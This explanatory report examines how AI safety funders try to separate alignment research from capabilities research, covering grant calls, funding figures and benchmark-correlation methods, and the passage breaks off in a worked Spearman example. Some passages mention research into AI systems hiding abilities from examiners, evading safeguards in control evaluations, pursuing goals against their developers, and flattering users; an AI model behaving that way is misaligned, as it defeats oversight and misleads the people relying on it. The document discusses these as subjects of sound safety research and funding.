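# How AI safety funders sort research into alignment and capabilities

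## Alignment, capabilities and dual-use research

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and above all how to keep very capable systems under human control. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it. Funders who want to make AI safer without making it powerful sooner try to separate alignment research (roughly, work on what AI systems aim at) from capabilities research (work on what they can do). Much research advances both, and these funders usually have to choose projects before anyone has run an experiment.

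### Properties of a system, labels for research

Alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of an AI system. Its capabilities are the tasks it can do, and how well and efficiently it does them. It is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers and users intend. An AI agent that plans well and writes good software in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it is capable but misaligned. A weak chatbot may be aligned but not very capable if it pursues its users' goals but makes arithmetic mistakes.

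People also use the words "alignment" and "capabilities" to sort research. Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research is work that makes systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply. A single project can fit both definitions, because the first depends on the work's aim and the second on its effect. Researchers also dispute where alignment research ends, and some prefer to define it by the problem it addresses.

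A language model trained only to continue text may respond to a request for a soup recipe with five more requests for recipes, because text on the internet often runs that way. Its developers can train it to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Afterwards the model gives the recipe. This is a gain in alignment, because the model does what the user wants, and a gain in capabilities, because it is now useful for a task it used to fail at. It is less clear whether the project was alignment research, since a team worried about runaway AI and a team with a chatbot to sell could have run the same experiment.

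Broad definitions do not help to separate alignment research from capabilities research. If "capabilities" covers anything that makes AI more useful, alignment research becomes a small part of capabilities research. If "alignment" covers anything that brings a model's answers closer to what users want, it includes work on faster computer chips, because training with more computing power also has that effect. Some cases are still fairly clear. Better chips and faster training algorithms are capabilities work on any ordinary reading, while research into how to make an AI honest when a dishonest one would sell just as well is alignment work.

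Two other kinds of research, interpretability and evaluations, are also contested. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals on both, including probes that read a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions, and tests of whether a model can hide dangerous abilities from its examiners. But understanding how a network works may also help engineers improve it, and a hard test of ability gives developers a target to train towards.

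### What "dual use" means

The phrase "dual use" is older than this dispute. In export control it describes goods and technology with both civil and military uses. Biologists and their regulators instead use it to describe research. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual-use research as work "conducted for legitimate purposes" whose results people can use for good or harm, and it warns that its use of the term does not indicate which export rules apply.

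Dual-use research includes a large part of biology, so regulators needed a narrower class, "dual use research of concern". The US Government's 2012 *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* defined this class as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Reviewers looked at work with 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and at seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a pathogen spread more easily.

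The definition already assumes that the research has a legitimate purpose, so classification depends on what others could do with the results rather than on the researcher's motive. Aims still mattered in the 2012 review, which covered work that "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect. Aiming at the effect was enough to bring a project under review, but projects without that aim could also be covered. In 2024 the US Government clarified that "reasonably anticipated" means experts in the area would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be confident of it, but an outcome that is technically possible and highly unlikely does not count.

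The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but one day earlier the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. It creates a new main category, "dangerous gain-of-function research", and bars federal funding for it. Work on a pathogen or toxin falls into this category if it aims to produce, produces or runs a substantial risk of producing one of seven listed outcomes, and could also seriously harm society. Work that might qualify first goes to an independent review body, and purely computational research is exempt from the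 ban unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The new policy drops the list of agents, but its test still depends mainly on predicting what research will lead to, and it keeps the 2024 explanation of likelihood almost word for word. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous work stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews.

In AI safety, dual-use research means research whose results can advance both safety and capabilities. The term is only partly analogous to its use in biology, where a dangerous virus does harm if somebody misuses it or it escapes. A safety result can lead to a more capable AI model through ordinary, proper use, and many people would call that a benefit. Open Philanthropy argued that many current safety techniques depend on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers, and will probably stop working once systems advance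 far enough. If so, research that speeds up capabilities could bring those systems before better safety techniques are ready.

Funders therefore rely on two terms when they debate these projects. A capabilities externality is the advance in general capabilities that a safety project causes as a side effect. Differential progress means speeding up safety relative to capabilities, rather than speeding up both. A project with excellent safety results may bring no differential progress if its externality is large enough. A reviewer of virus research has seven named outcomes to look for, while a reviewer of AI safety research has to anticipate "faster general progress in AI", which is much vaguer.

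### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It is a foundation whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes the change to its growing number of donors. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

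Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is a smaller funder that concentrates on academic research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that itself makes grants, puts the foundation's AI safety giving at $10 million in 2025. It also notes that the foundation's wider AI portfolio leans towards beneficial uses and faster capabilities, so one funder can support both safety and capabilities work.

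Small funds back individuals and new projects that large foundations tend to miss. The best known, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed in August 2026. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, reported at the time that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing management said the fund was closing because other funders had moved into the area, the managers had other work they valued more, and unusual grants created legal friction. EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with grants typically below $150,000.

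Governments also fund safety research. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. AI companies employ their own safety researchers and also contribute to outside funds like the Alignment Project. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a new funder that may soon rank second. As of 1 November 2026, it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants or a way to apply for AI safety funding.

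These are Manifund's best guesses for AI safety giving. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
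| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2m | $4m |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund counts everything from two of Coefficient's funds. Adding the other funders in the bulletin brings the total to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The totals include some money twice, where one funder gives to another, and exclude government programmes and companies' spending on their own teams.

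Nine years earlier, in 2017, donors gave around $9 million to the field, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from an organisation that Coefficient largely funds. That figure matches the $9.09 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) forecast early that year and called "a very loose guess". The forecast included $2.1 million of spending inside companies and $1.5 million at universities, so donors probably gave less. On any reading of these figures, the field has since grown at least fiftyfold.

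### From expression of interest to award

A grant often begins with a request for proposals (RFP), a public call in which a funder states what it will pay for and how it will judge applications. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call, in grants of mostly $50,000 to $5 million across 21 research areas. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the foundation aimed to reply within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to submit research plans, a timeline, a budget and a description of how their organisation worked. Small grants usually required only a short video call in addition, while larger ones involved more discussion of the foundation's main doubts. The foundation aimed to decide within roughly two months of the application, and paid only after legal checks.

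Many grants are made without a call for proposals. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, and its staff sometimes think of a project first and then look for someone to run it. Either way, one grantmaker usually investigates and writes up the case, after talking to the applicants' former colleagues and to neutral experts. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the record of similar grants. Formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less common than in other areas of philanthropy. The grantmaker may also attach conditions or pay for only part of the work, an obvious option when part of a project looks like safety and part looks like product development.

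Grant approval has been getting faster. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the foundation approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

### Two ways to be wrong

A funder sorting proposals can err by funding work that mainly speeds up capabilities or by rejecting work that would have helped safety. Given the same information, a stricter funder makes the first error less often and the second more often, so reducing both requires better information.

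Funding the wrong dual-use project can do more harm than wasting the grant. Small funds often accept a high rate of failure. EA Funds, for example, expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and relies on an occasional great success to make up for the rest. That reasoning works well when the worst result is nothing, but less well for dual-use research, where a project can succeed on its own terms and still leave safety further behind. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants for advocacy that set off a political backlash, or for poor research that discredited a promising approach. It would be much harder to recognise afterwards that a grant had brought a capabilities advance forward by a few months.

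Wrongly rejecting a project is an even harder mistake to notice, because the funder rarely learns what the project would have found. Another funder may step in, but perhaps too late. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, described two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start a new organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. A rejection may even advance capabilities, which the funder wanted to avoid, if the applicant then takes a job building more capable models.

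A rejection does not show how the funder classified the work. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to focus on its most important bets, and it names staff time as the main limit on its impact.

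## What AI safety funding calls ask of a proposal

Funders often don't tell applicants why they rejected a proposal. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving told applicants not to expect feedback on most rejections. The published calls are therefore some of the best public evidence of how funders sort research.

In most calls, funders assess whether the work is relevant, the plan is realistic, and the team can carry it out within the budget. Few calls include a question about how the project would affect AI capabilities. Funders who worry about this sometimes exclude capabilities work in the rules or choose topics that leave less room for it. Others assess the risk themselves before launching the call, and at least one asks applicants about it.

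### Excluding projects by how they improve safety

The clearest exclusion is in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 grants for machine-learning systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. It ruled out proposals whose safety gains come "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures that have nothing to do with safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

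Suppose a team wants self-driving cars to have fewer accidents. With a better image classifier, the car would misread fewer road signs and probably crash less often, but the project is out of scope because the whole gain comes from accuracy. A monitor that slows the car when road conditions are unlike anything in its training data is in scope, because it can improve safety while accuracy stays the same. The rule excludes projects that use the easiest argument for presenting capabilities work as safety work, which is that a better system makes fewer mistakes.

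Some readers thought it did more than that. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, described research with high capabilities externalities as "explicitly out of scope". A commenter disagreed, arguing that NSF had excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent on standard measures. The commenter thought that work improving a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) might still qualify. So might tools or insights into how a model works, even if they were more useful for capabilities than for safety.

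The commenter was right about the wording. NSF's rule concerns how a project makes a system safer, whereas a capabilities externality depends on what else the project does. An interpretability tool that exposes a model's hidden flaws improves safety directly and so satisfies the rule, even if engineers use it to build much stronger models. NSF even invited similar work in its programme description, which mentions new ways to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic and "methods for improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". The rule can also exclude a project with hardly any externality, such as a more accurate classifier for one kind of medical scan.

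NSF also gave reviewers little help in applying the rule. It required every proposal to have four labelled sections, on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the validation, and said it would return any proposal that lacked one. None of the four covered effects on capabilities, so reviewers had to work out for themselves whether a safety gain was "downstream" of performance. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme.

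The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, applies a similar exclusion in its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. The fellowships pay five years of tuition and a $40,000 annual stipend to students of "AI existential safety", meaning research on how to avoid catastrophes such as human extinction. Research that makes AI systems more competent in general does not automatically count. The institute's examples are better generative modelling and agents that pursue objectives with only a partial view of their surroundings. Interpretability counts to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system's future behaviour could cause such a catastrophe. This condition addresses part of the commenter's worry about NSF.

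Research on general competence can still qualify if it belongs to a coherent plan for using the results to reduce existential risk. This is reasonable, since some safety methods need a capable system to work on. But it rewards applicants for writing such a plan, and a reviewer can judge whether a plan is coherent much more easily than whether anyone will carry it out. The institute is not accepting fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme.

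A scope rule can also exclude dual-use projects for reasons unrelated to capabilities. The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants were for work on the society and infrastructure around AI rather than on the models themselves. The guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), gives the example of AI-generated misinformation. Training a model to be more factual was out of scope, while helping people to trust legitimate content was in scope. Making a model more factual is a clear case of dual-use research, but the funder could reject it without considering its effect on capabilities.

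### Sorting by topic

In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy sorted work mainly by listing 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites, including control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold when an AI is trying to get around them. It set a high bar for three others: conceptual work on AI risk, wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and new kinds of model that are easier to interpret. It also narrowed the problem within some areas. In jailbreak research, for instance, it wanted inputs that bring out competent, goal-directed misbehaviour.

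It also told applicants that it might ask them to connect their work to two scenarios. In one, companies and governments give important roles to AI agents of roughly human ability, and some of those agents turn out to have goals that conflict with their developers' goals. In the other, AI advances far beyond human level and today's safety techniques are no longer adequate.

A team with a faster training algorithm can see from the list of topics that the call is not for them, but the list is little help in sorting projects within a topic. One of the favourite areas, practical uses of interpretability, includes "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Safety testers need this to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, and product teams want it to improve their products. Another area was models that are weak in a single step but much stronger when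 they reason at length in words. People could then read the reasoning, which helps oversight, but long written reasoning has also been one of the industry's main routes to more capable models. An applicant could honestly connect either project to both safety and capabilities.

Open Philanthropy said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew, so the favourites and high bars should not be read as a ranking by externality either.

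The foundation chose topics more narrowly in a separate call for tests of AI abilities, now published as Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* (2025). A new benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) had to measure an ability directly relevant to some plausible route to a global catastrophe. The foundation preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks, to tests of general ones, such as coding, on the grounds that a test should measure what it is meant to measure. This preference probably reduces externalities too, because training a model towards a general coding benchmark gives a company a better product, while skill at cyberattacks is harder to sell.

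The first ability on the foundation's list, however, was AI research. The foundation wanted to know when AI could do the work of top AI researchers, because AI might then advance faster than society could respond. A good benchmark for this would provide warning, but also give developers a target for the ability most likely to speed up everything else. None of the five necessary criteria for new benchmarks addresses the risk of giving developers that target.

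### Weighing the risk before launching a call

In 2023, Open Philanthropy called for benchmarks for LLM agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. It wanted hard, realistic tasks that would settle arguments about how close these agents were to doing human jobs or causing great harm. It acknowledged a plausible argument that such benchmarks would accelerate dangerous AI, but concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk. It eventually made $25 million in grants.

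Before launching the call, the foundation consulted people outside the team. Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was worried about the "unilateralist's curse": if many funders could each launch a risky project alone, the one that does is likely to be whichever most overestimates its value. She wrote to 47 senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years (Cotra 2023, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*). She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive about the call, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

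The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not acting against the judgement of her peers. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, the 25 supporters would still have been a majority of those she asked. But she chose whom to ask, and acknowledged that the result depended on that choice. Many respondents were also less sure than the totals suggest, and 11 said they felt torn at first.

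A favourable verdict on a whole call does not help anyone choose between proposals. To one respondent, Oliver Habryka, a $5 million run to train advanced language models on many game environments seemed bad, but some smaller training runs under $1 million were probably good. Open Philanthropy expected grants of $0.3 million to $3 million, which made such a large run unlikely, but the main safeguard at the project level was a rule excluding proposals whose main aim was a better agent. A team could still improve an agent incidentally while finding out how well current ones performed. The slides for the call's webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, add that in some cases a team could reduce the risk by not releasing its benchmark.

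In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, the forum user defun (2024) complained that two of the grants went to people who advance capabilities. Open Philanthropy had given about $1 million to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal was to build intelligent agents. It had also given about $550,000 to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of office and programming tasks on the web. The leader of that benchmark, Graham Neubig, had co-founded a company that was building an open-source software agent called OpenDevin.

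Both grants fit the rule because both paid for a benchmark. The rule covers a project's main output, but defun was objecting to the same researchers' other work. People who build agents are arguably the best qualified to test them, but also the best placed to use the results. The benefits of the benchmarks are easier to document than the acceleration. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving noted that government institutes in the UK and the US had used benchmarks from the 2023 call to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Nobody has a comparable list of advances that those benchmarks sped up.

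### The forecasting call's reasons

Coefficient Giving made a similar assessment for its call on forecasting and sound reasoning, and this time gave its reasons in the call itself. It planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI that makes better forecasts, on tools such as fact-checkers, and on research into whether models reason well. It said this work could speed up capabilities because projects might produce useful training data and benchmarks might encourage developers to chase higher scores. It judged the net effect more likely to be positive, for several reasons, some better than others.

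The foundation first pointed to the modest scale of its funding, and ten million dollars is very little compared with what AI companies spend. A small sum can still have a large effect, because a good dataset or benchmark costs little to make and every developer can use it. The foundation relied on this elsewhere in the call, where it hoped that public evaluations would start a "race to the top" among AI companies. If a small sum can push the industry towards truthfulness, it can also push it towards greater capabilities.

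It also argued that the projects would concern downstream tasks rather than fundamental improvements to models. That is true of a fact-checker, or of software that breaks a vague question into several that people can forecast, but less true of other work the foundation invited, such as AI forecasters that might beat the best humans, and automatically generated questions for training them. Forecasting questions are convenient for reinforcement learning because anyone can check the answers once the date has passed. The call cites evidence that models trained with more computing power make more accurate forecasts, so forecasting skill probably depends a good deal on general ability.

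The foundation also argued from the nature of the work, which it expected to make models more transparent, better calibrated and more truthful. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A model can improve its calibration without knowing anything new, by stating its confidence more accurately, and this helps people decide when to rely on it. But the foundation's measure of accuracy also rewards informativeness, which means giving high probabilities to things that then happen. A model that gets better at this has become more capable, and good predictions are useful for almost any goal, including bad ones. The argument is therefore strong for some of the projects and weak for others.

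Finally, the foundation wrote that it had carefully defined the scope to avoid encouraging abilities with "agentic or deceptive potential". This is the most useful of its reasons for telling proposals apart, but it does not seem to have been included in the judging criteria. The two main criteria were how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could improve high-stakes decisions, and the details under each do not mention acceleration. An applicant whose forecasting method would also improve general reasoning had no reason to mention that effect.

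The call's background material contains a better argument, though the foundation does not connect it with acceleration. The foundation expected AI companies to reduce blatant factual errors anyway, since these put customers off, and it wanted to fund what companies might not provide by default. Its clearest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. Mild flattery often makes users happier, so companies have some reason not to fix it. Research on sycophancy could therefore make models more trustworthy without speeding up work that companies were already rushing to do.

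On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It promised to finish evaluating the proposals but expected to fund fewer than it had planned. The announcement gave no reason, so it is not evidence that worries about acceleration led to the closure.

### Asking applicants directly

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, asks applicants to consider whether their research might do harm, for example by contributing to more dangerous systems, and whether they can mitigate this. These questions appear under the heading "Risk" in the criteria for its 2026 PhD fellowship, as reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI. The criteria also cover how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without the applicant. When the foundation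 launched the fellowship, it said the central criteria were the same as for its regular grantmaking, so these questions probably apply to its other grants too. The next round, the *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, is open until 20 December 2026.

The Cooperative AI Foundation wants differential progress but, unusually, it supports making AI more capable, provided the new abilities raise social welfare in a wide range of settings. It calls abilities "dual-use" if they also help an AI deceive, manipulate or disempower others. For example, understanding other agents helps an AI both cooperate with them and deceive them, and an AI that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. In its guidance on research areas, the foundation asks for definitions and metrics that separate desirable from undesirable uses of such abilities.

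Applicants have an incentive to play down the danger of their work, but asking them about it still gives reviewers a written answer to check. The part about mitigation may be the most useful, because an applicant can offer a specific measure, such as keeping a dataset private, and the funder can make it a condition of the grant.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also screens out some capabilities work indirectly. In *Research Grants 2025*, it told applicants that it was unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because such work can usually find money elsewhere. That would exclude a good deal of capabilities research, as well as safety research with commercial value.

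### Calls with no capabilities criterion

Two of the larger recent programmes publish detailed criteria that do not mention effects on capabilities. According to UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers of first-stage applications in 2025 asked five questions:

- Is the proposal relevant?
- Is it feasible?
- Is it innovative?
- Is it actionable?
- Are the team and its requested resources likely to deliver?

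"Actionable" includes how well the research fits the needs of industry or regulators, so being useful to companies might even help a proposal. Successful teams could also be offered venture capital for commercial alignment products.

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI offers up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. Schmidt Sciences lists six considerations: fit with its research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost-effectiveness. It also lists common reasons why proposals fail, such as vague methods or a lack of focus. Neither list mentions capabilities.

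Later in 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the UK research agency ARIA and Google.org in a $10 million call on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations, six of them nearly the same as Schmidt's. The other two are "philanthropic fit", meaning whether companies are unlikely to solve the problem because of some failure of markets, coordination or incentives, and an allowance for each funder's own conditions. The joint list omits the Cooperative AI Foundation's question about more dangerous systems.

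| Funder | Call | Sum | Test for capabilities effects | Where the test sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, with Open Philanthropy | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | $20m planned | No safety gains that come mainly through standard performance metrics | Scope rule |
| Open Philanthropy | LLM agent benchmarks, 2023 | $25m granted | No projects mainly about better agents; funder weighed acceleration | Eligibility rule; survey before launch |
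| Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety, 2025 | About $40m planned | No general test in the main text | Topic list does the sorting |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | Alignment Project, 2025 | Over £27m awarded | None among five criteria | – |
| Future of Life Institute | PhD fellowships, 2025 | Tuition and $40,000 a year each | General competence needs a plan for reducing existential risk | Definition of eligible research |
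| Cooperative AI Foundation | PhD fellowships, 2025 | Up to $40,000 a year each, plus tuition | Could the work contribute to more dangerous systems? | Question to applicants |
| Coefficient Giving | Forecasting and sound reasoning, closed 2026 | $8m–$10m planned | Funder weighed acceleration | Text of the call, not the criteria |
| Schmidt Sciences | Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Up to $5m or more per project | None among six considerations | Scope list excludes some likely cases |
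| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Multi-agent safety, 2026 | $10m | None among eight considerations; asks about market failure | – |

Funders that set no criterion for dual-use research may still have considered the problem, since their scope rules may already exclude the worst cases. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, excludes near-term product engineering and tests of general ability with no clear link to safety. It treats part of the dual-use problem as a subject for research, such as whether giving AI a richer model of the world makes it more robust or mainly better at getting around constraints. The UK AI Security Institute limited the Alignment Project to work on alignment and control, and wanted ways to reduce the risks from misaligned systems.

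Reviewers can also raise the issue under another heading. Schmidt Sciences asks for a plausible argument that a project will meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced AI, and a reviewer who expected a large externality could mark the proposal down on that criterion. In the Alignment Project, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with an expert sponsor before an independent panel assessed them. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. That may matter a good deal, because the fund has grown well beyond its initial £15 million and has made awards to more than 60 projects. UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists 16 backers, including AI companies, and they may not agree about which capabilities effects matter. The institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

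The published lists show that these funders did not require applicants to address the question of capabilities externalities. Reviewers then have to rely on what they already know about how a result might spread, and some will know much more than others. One reviewer could treat a proposal's capabilities externality as disqualifying while another treats it as irrelevant, and neither would have to write down why.

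## Judging research by its measured effect on capabilities

Reviewers would have less to disagree about if someone measured capabilities externalities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risk from AI, proposes that safety research should make AI systems safer while leaving their general capabilities nearly unchanged, and that researchers should run tests to show that it does. Two years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and ten colleagues measured how closely results on existing safety tests follow general capability. Both papers are old for the field, and later work has confirmed some of their findings and cast doubt on others.

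### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that greater intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes, but it can also do more damage if people misuse it or lose control of it. A better score on a safety test is therefore weak evidence of lower risk if the model also became more capable.

They illustrate this with a chart of three hypothetical models. Suppose model A scores 60 on a safety test and 60 on a test of general capabilities (the numbers are invented). A researcher could improve on it with model B, which scores 75 on safety and still 60 on capabilities, or with model C, which scores 75 on both. B and C are equally good on the safety test, but C's 15 extra points of capability are a capabilities externality, so it is less clear that C reduces the overall risk.

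The proposal contains two standards. The weaker is that a method should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which Hendrycks and Mazeika loosely call a ratio, and the stricter is that it should leave general capabilities roughly unchanged. A model that scored 90 on safety and 70 on capabilities would arguably meet the weaker standard but not the stricter one. Nobody can calculate the ratio literally, because points on a safety test and points on a reasoning test measure different things. A funder who adopts the weaker standard still has to decide how much extra capability is acceptable for a given gain in safety.

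For either standard, researchers measure how much their method improves the safety goal and whether it also improves results that usually correlate with general capability, such as accuracy at classifying photographs or reward in Atari games.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike those in a model's training data. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy and by how well they detected anomalies, and the more accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors. A team that trains a more accurate classifier therefore gets better anomaly detection as a by-product. A method aimed at detection can make differential progress by lifting a model above this trend, so that the model detects anomalies better than its accuracy would predict.

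NSF's exclusion would also rule out the more accurate classifier, but judging research by its measured effect on capabilities would rule out even a detection method that happened to make the classifier more accurate.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for individual projects, called an x-risk sheet. Researchers have to name a way their work could speed up progress in general capabilities. They also say whether it helps with general goals such as planning, reasoning or efficiency, and whether the safety gain comes from advancing other capabilities. As an informal way to guess whether a safety skill will improve as AI does, they say whether general cognitive ability predicts how well humans do the same task.

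The two measurements can miss a contribution to capabilities, as the completed sheet for a project called Jiminy Cricket shows. The project built 25 text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library to make a language model generate text faster. Tests of the agents' behavior would not have revealed this change. The sheet records it as a contribution to capabilities research, though a minor one because other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

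Some researchers object that studying certain safety problems requires advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems do not require this, and that safety researchers can let others build more capable systems and then study them. This is a good reply for a researcher choosing one project, but it is less convincing for a large foundation, which may have more money than it can spend on good projects that do not advance capabilities.

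### Reducing many test scores to one

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capabilities progress as safety progress. They published two versions with somewhat different figures, and the figures below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

They first collected scores for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text. The scores came from 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the models in rows and the benchmarks in columns, and rescaled each column to have the same average and spread. Otherwise, a benchmark with widely scattered scores would count for more than the others.

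They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's 12 scores to a single capabilities score. If there were only two benchmarks, each model could be plotted as a point on a graph. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, so the points would form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capabilities score is its position along that direction. The same method works with 12 benchmarks, where the cloud has 12 dimensions.

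In practice the score is a weighted sum:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. Benchmarks whose results rise and fall with the others get larger weights. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so one number describes most of the difference between strong and weak models. The remaining variance comes from what the benchmarks measure separately and from noise.

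For each safety benchmark, the team scored the same models, reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer, and calculated a rank correlation with the capabilities score. This correlation is +1 if the models rank in the same order on both scores, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if a model's rank on one score does not help to predict its rank on the other. As a check, the team also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training and got mostly similar results.

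### A worked example

Suppose five models, P to T, take two safety tests. The facts test checks whether they avoid common misconceptions. The pressure test checks whether they stay honest when a user wants them to lie. Rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 5 the highest.

| Model | Capability rank | Facts test: score (rank) | Pressure test: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 41 (1) | 64 (4) |
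| Q | 2 | 55 (3) | 38 (1) |
| R | 3 | 52 (2) | 57 (3) |
| S | 4 | 70 (4) | 71 (5) |
| T | 5 | 83 (5) | 49 (2) |

When there are no ties, the formula for Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. With five models, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120.

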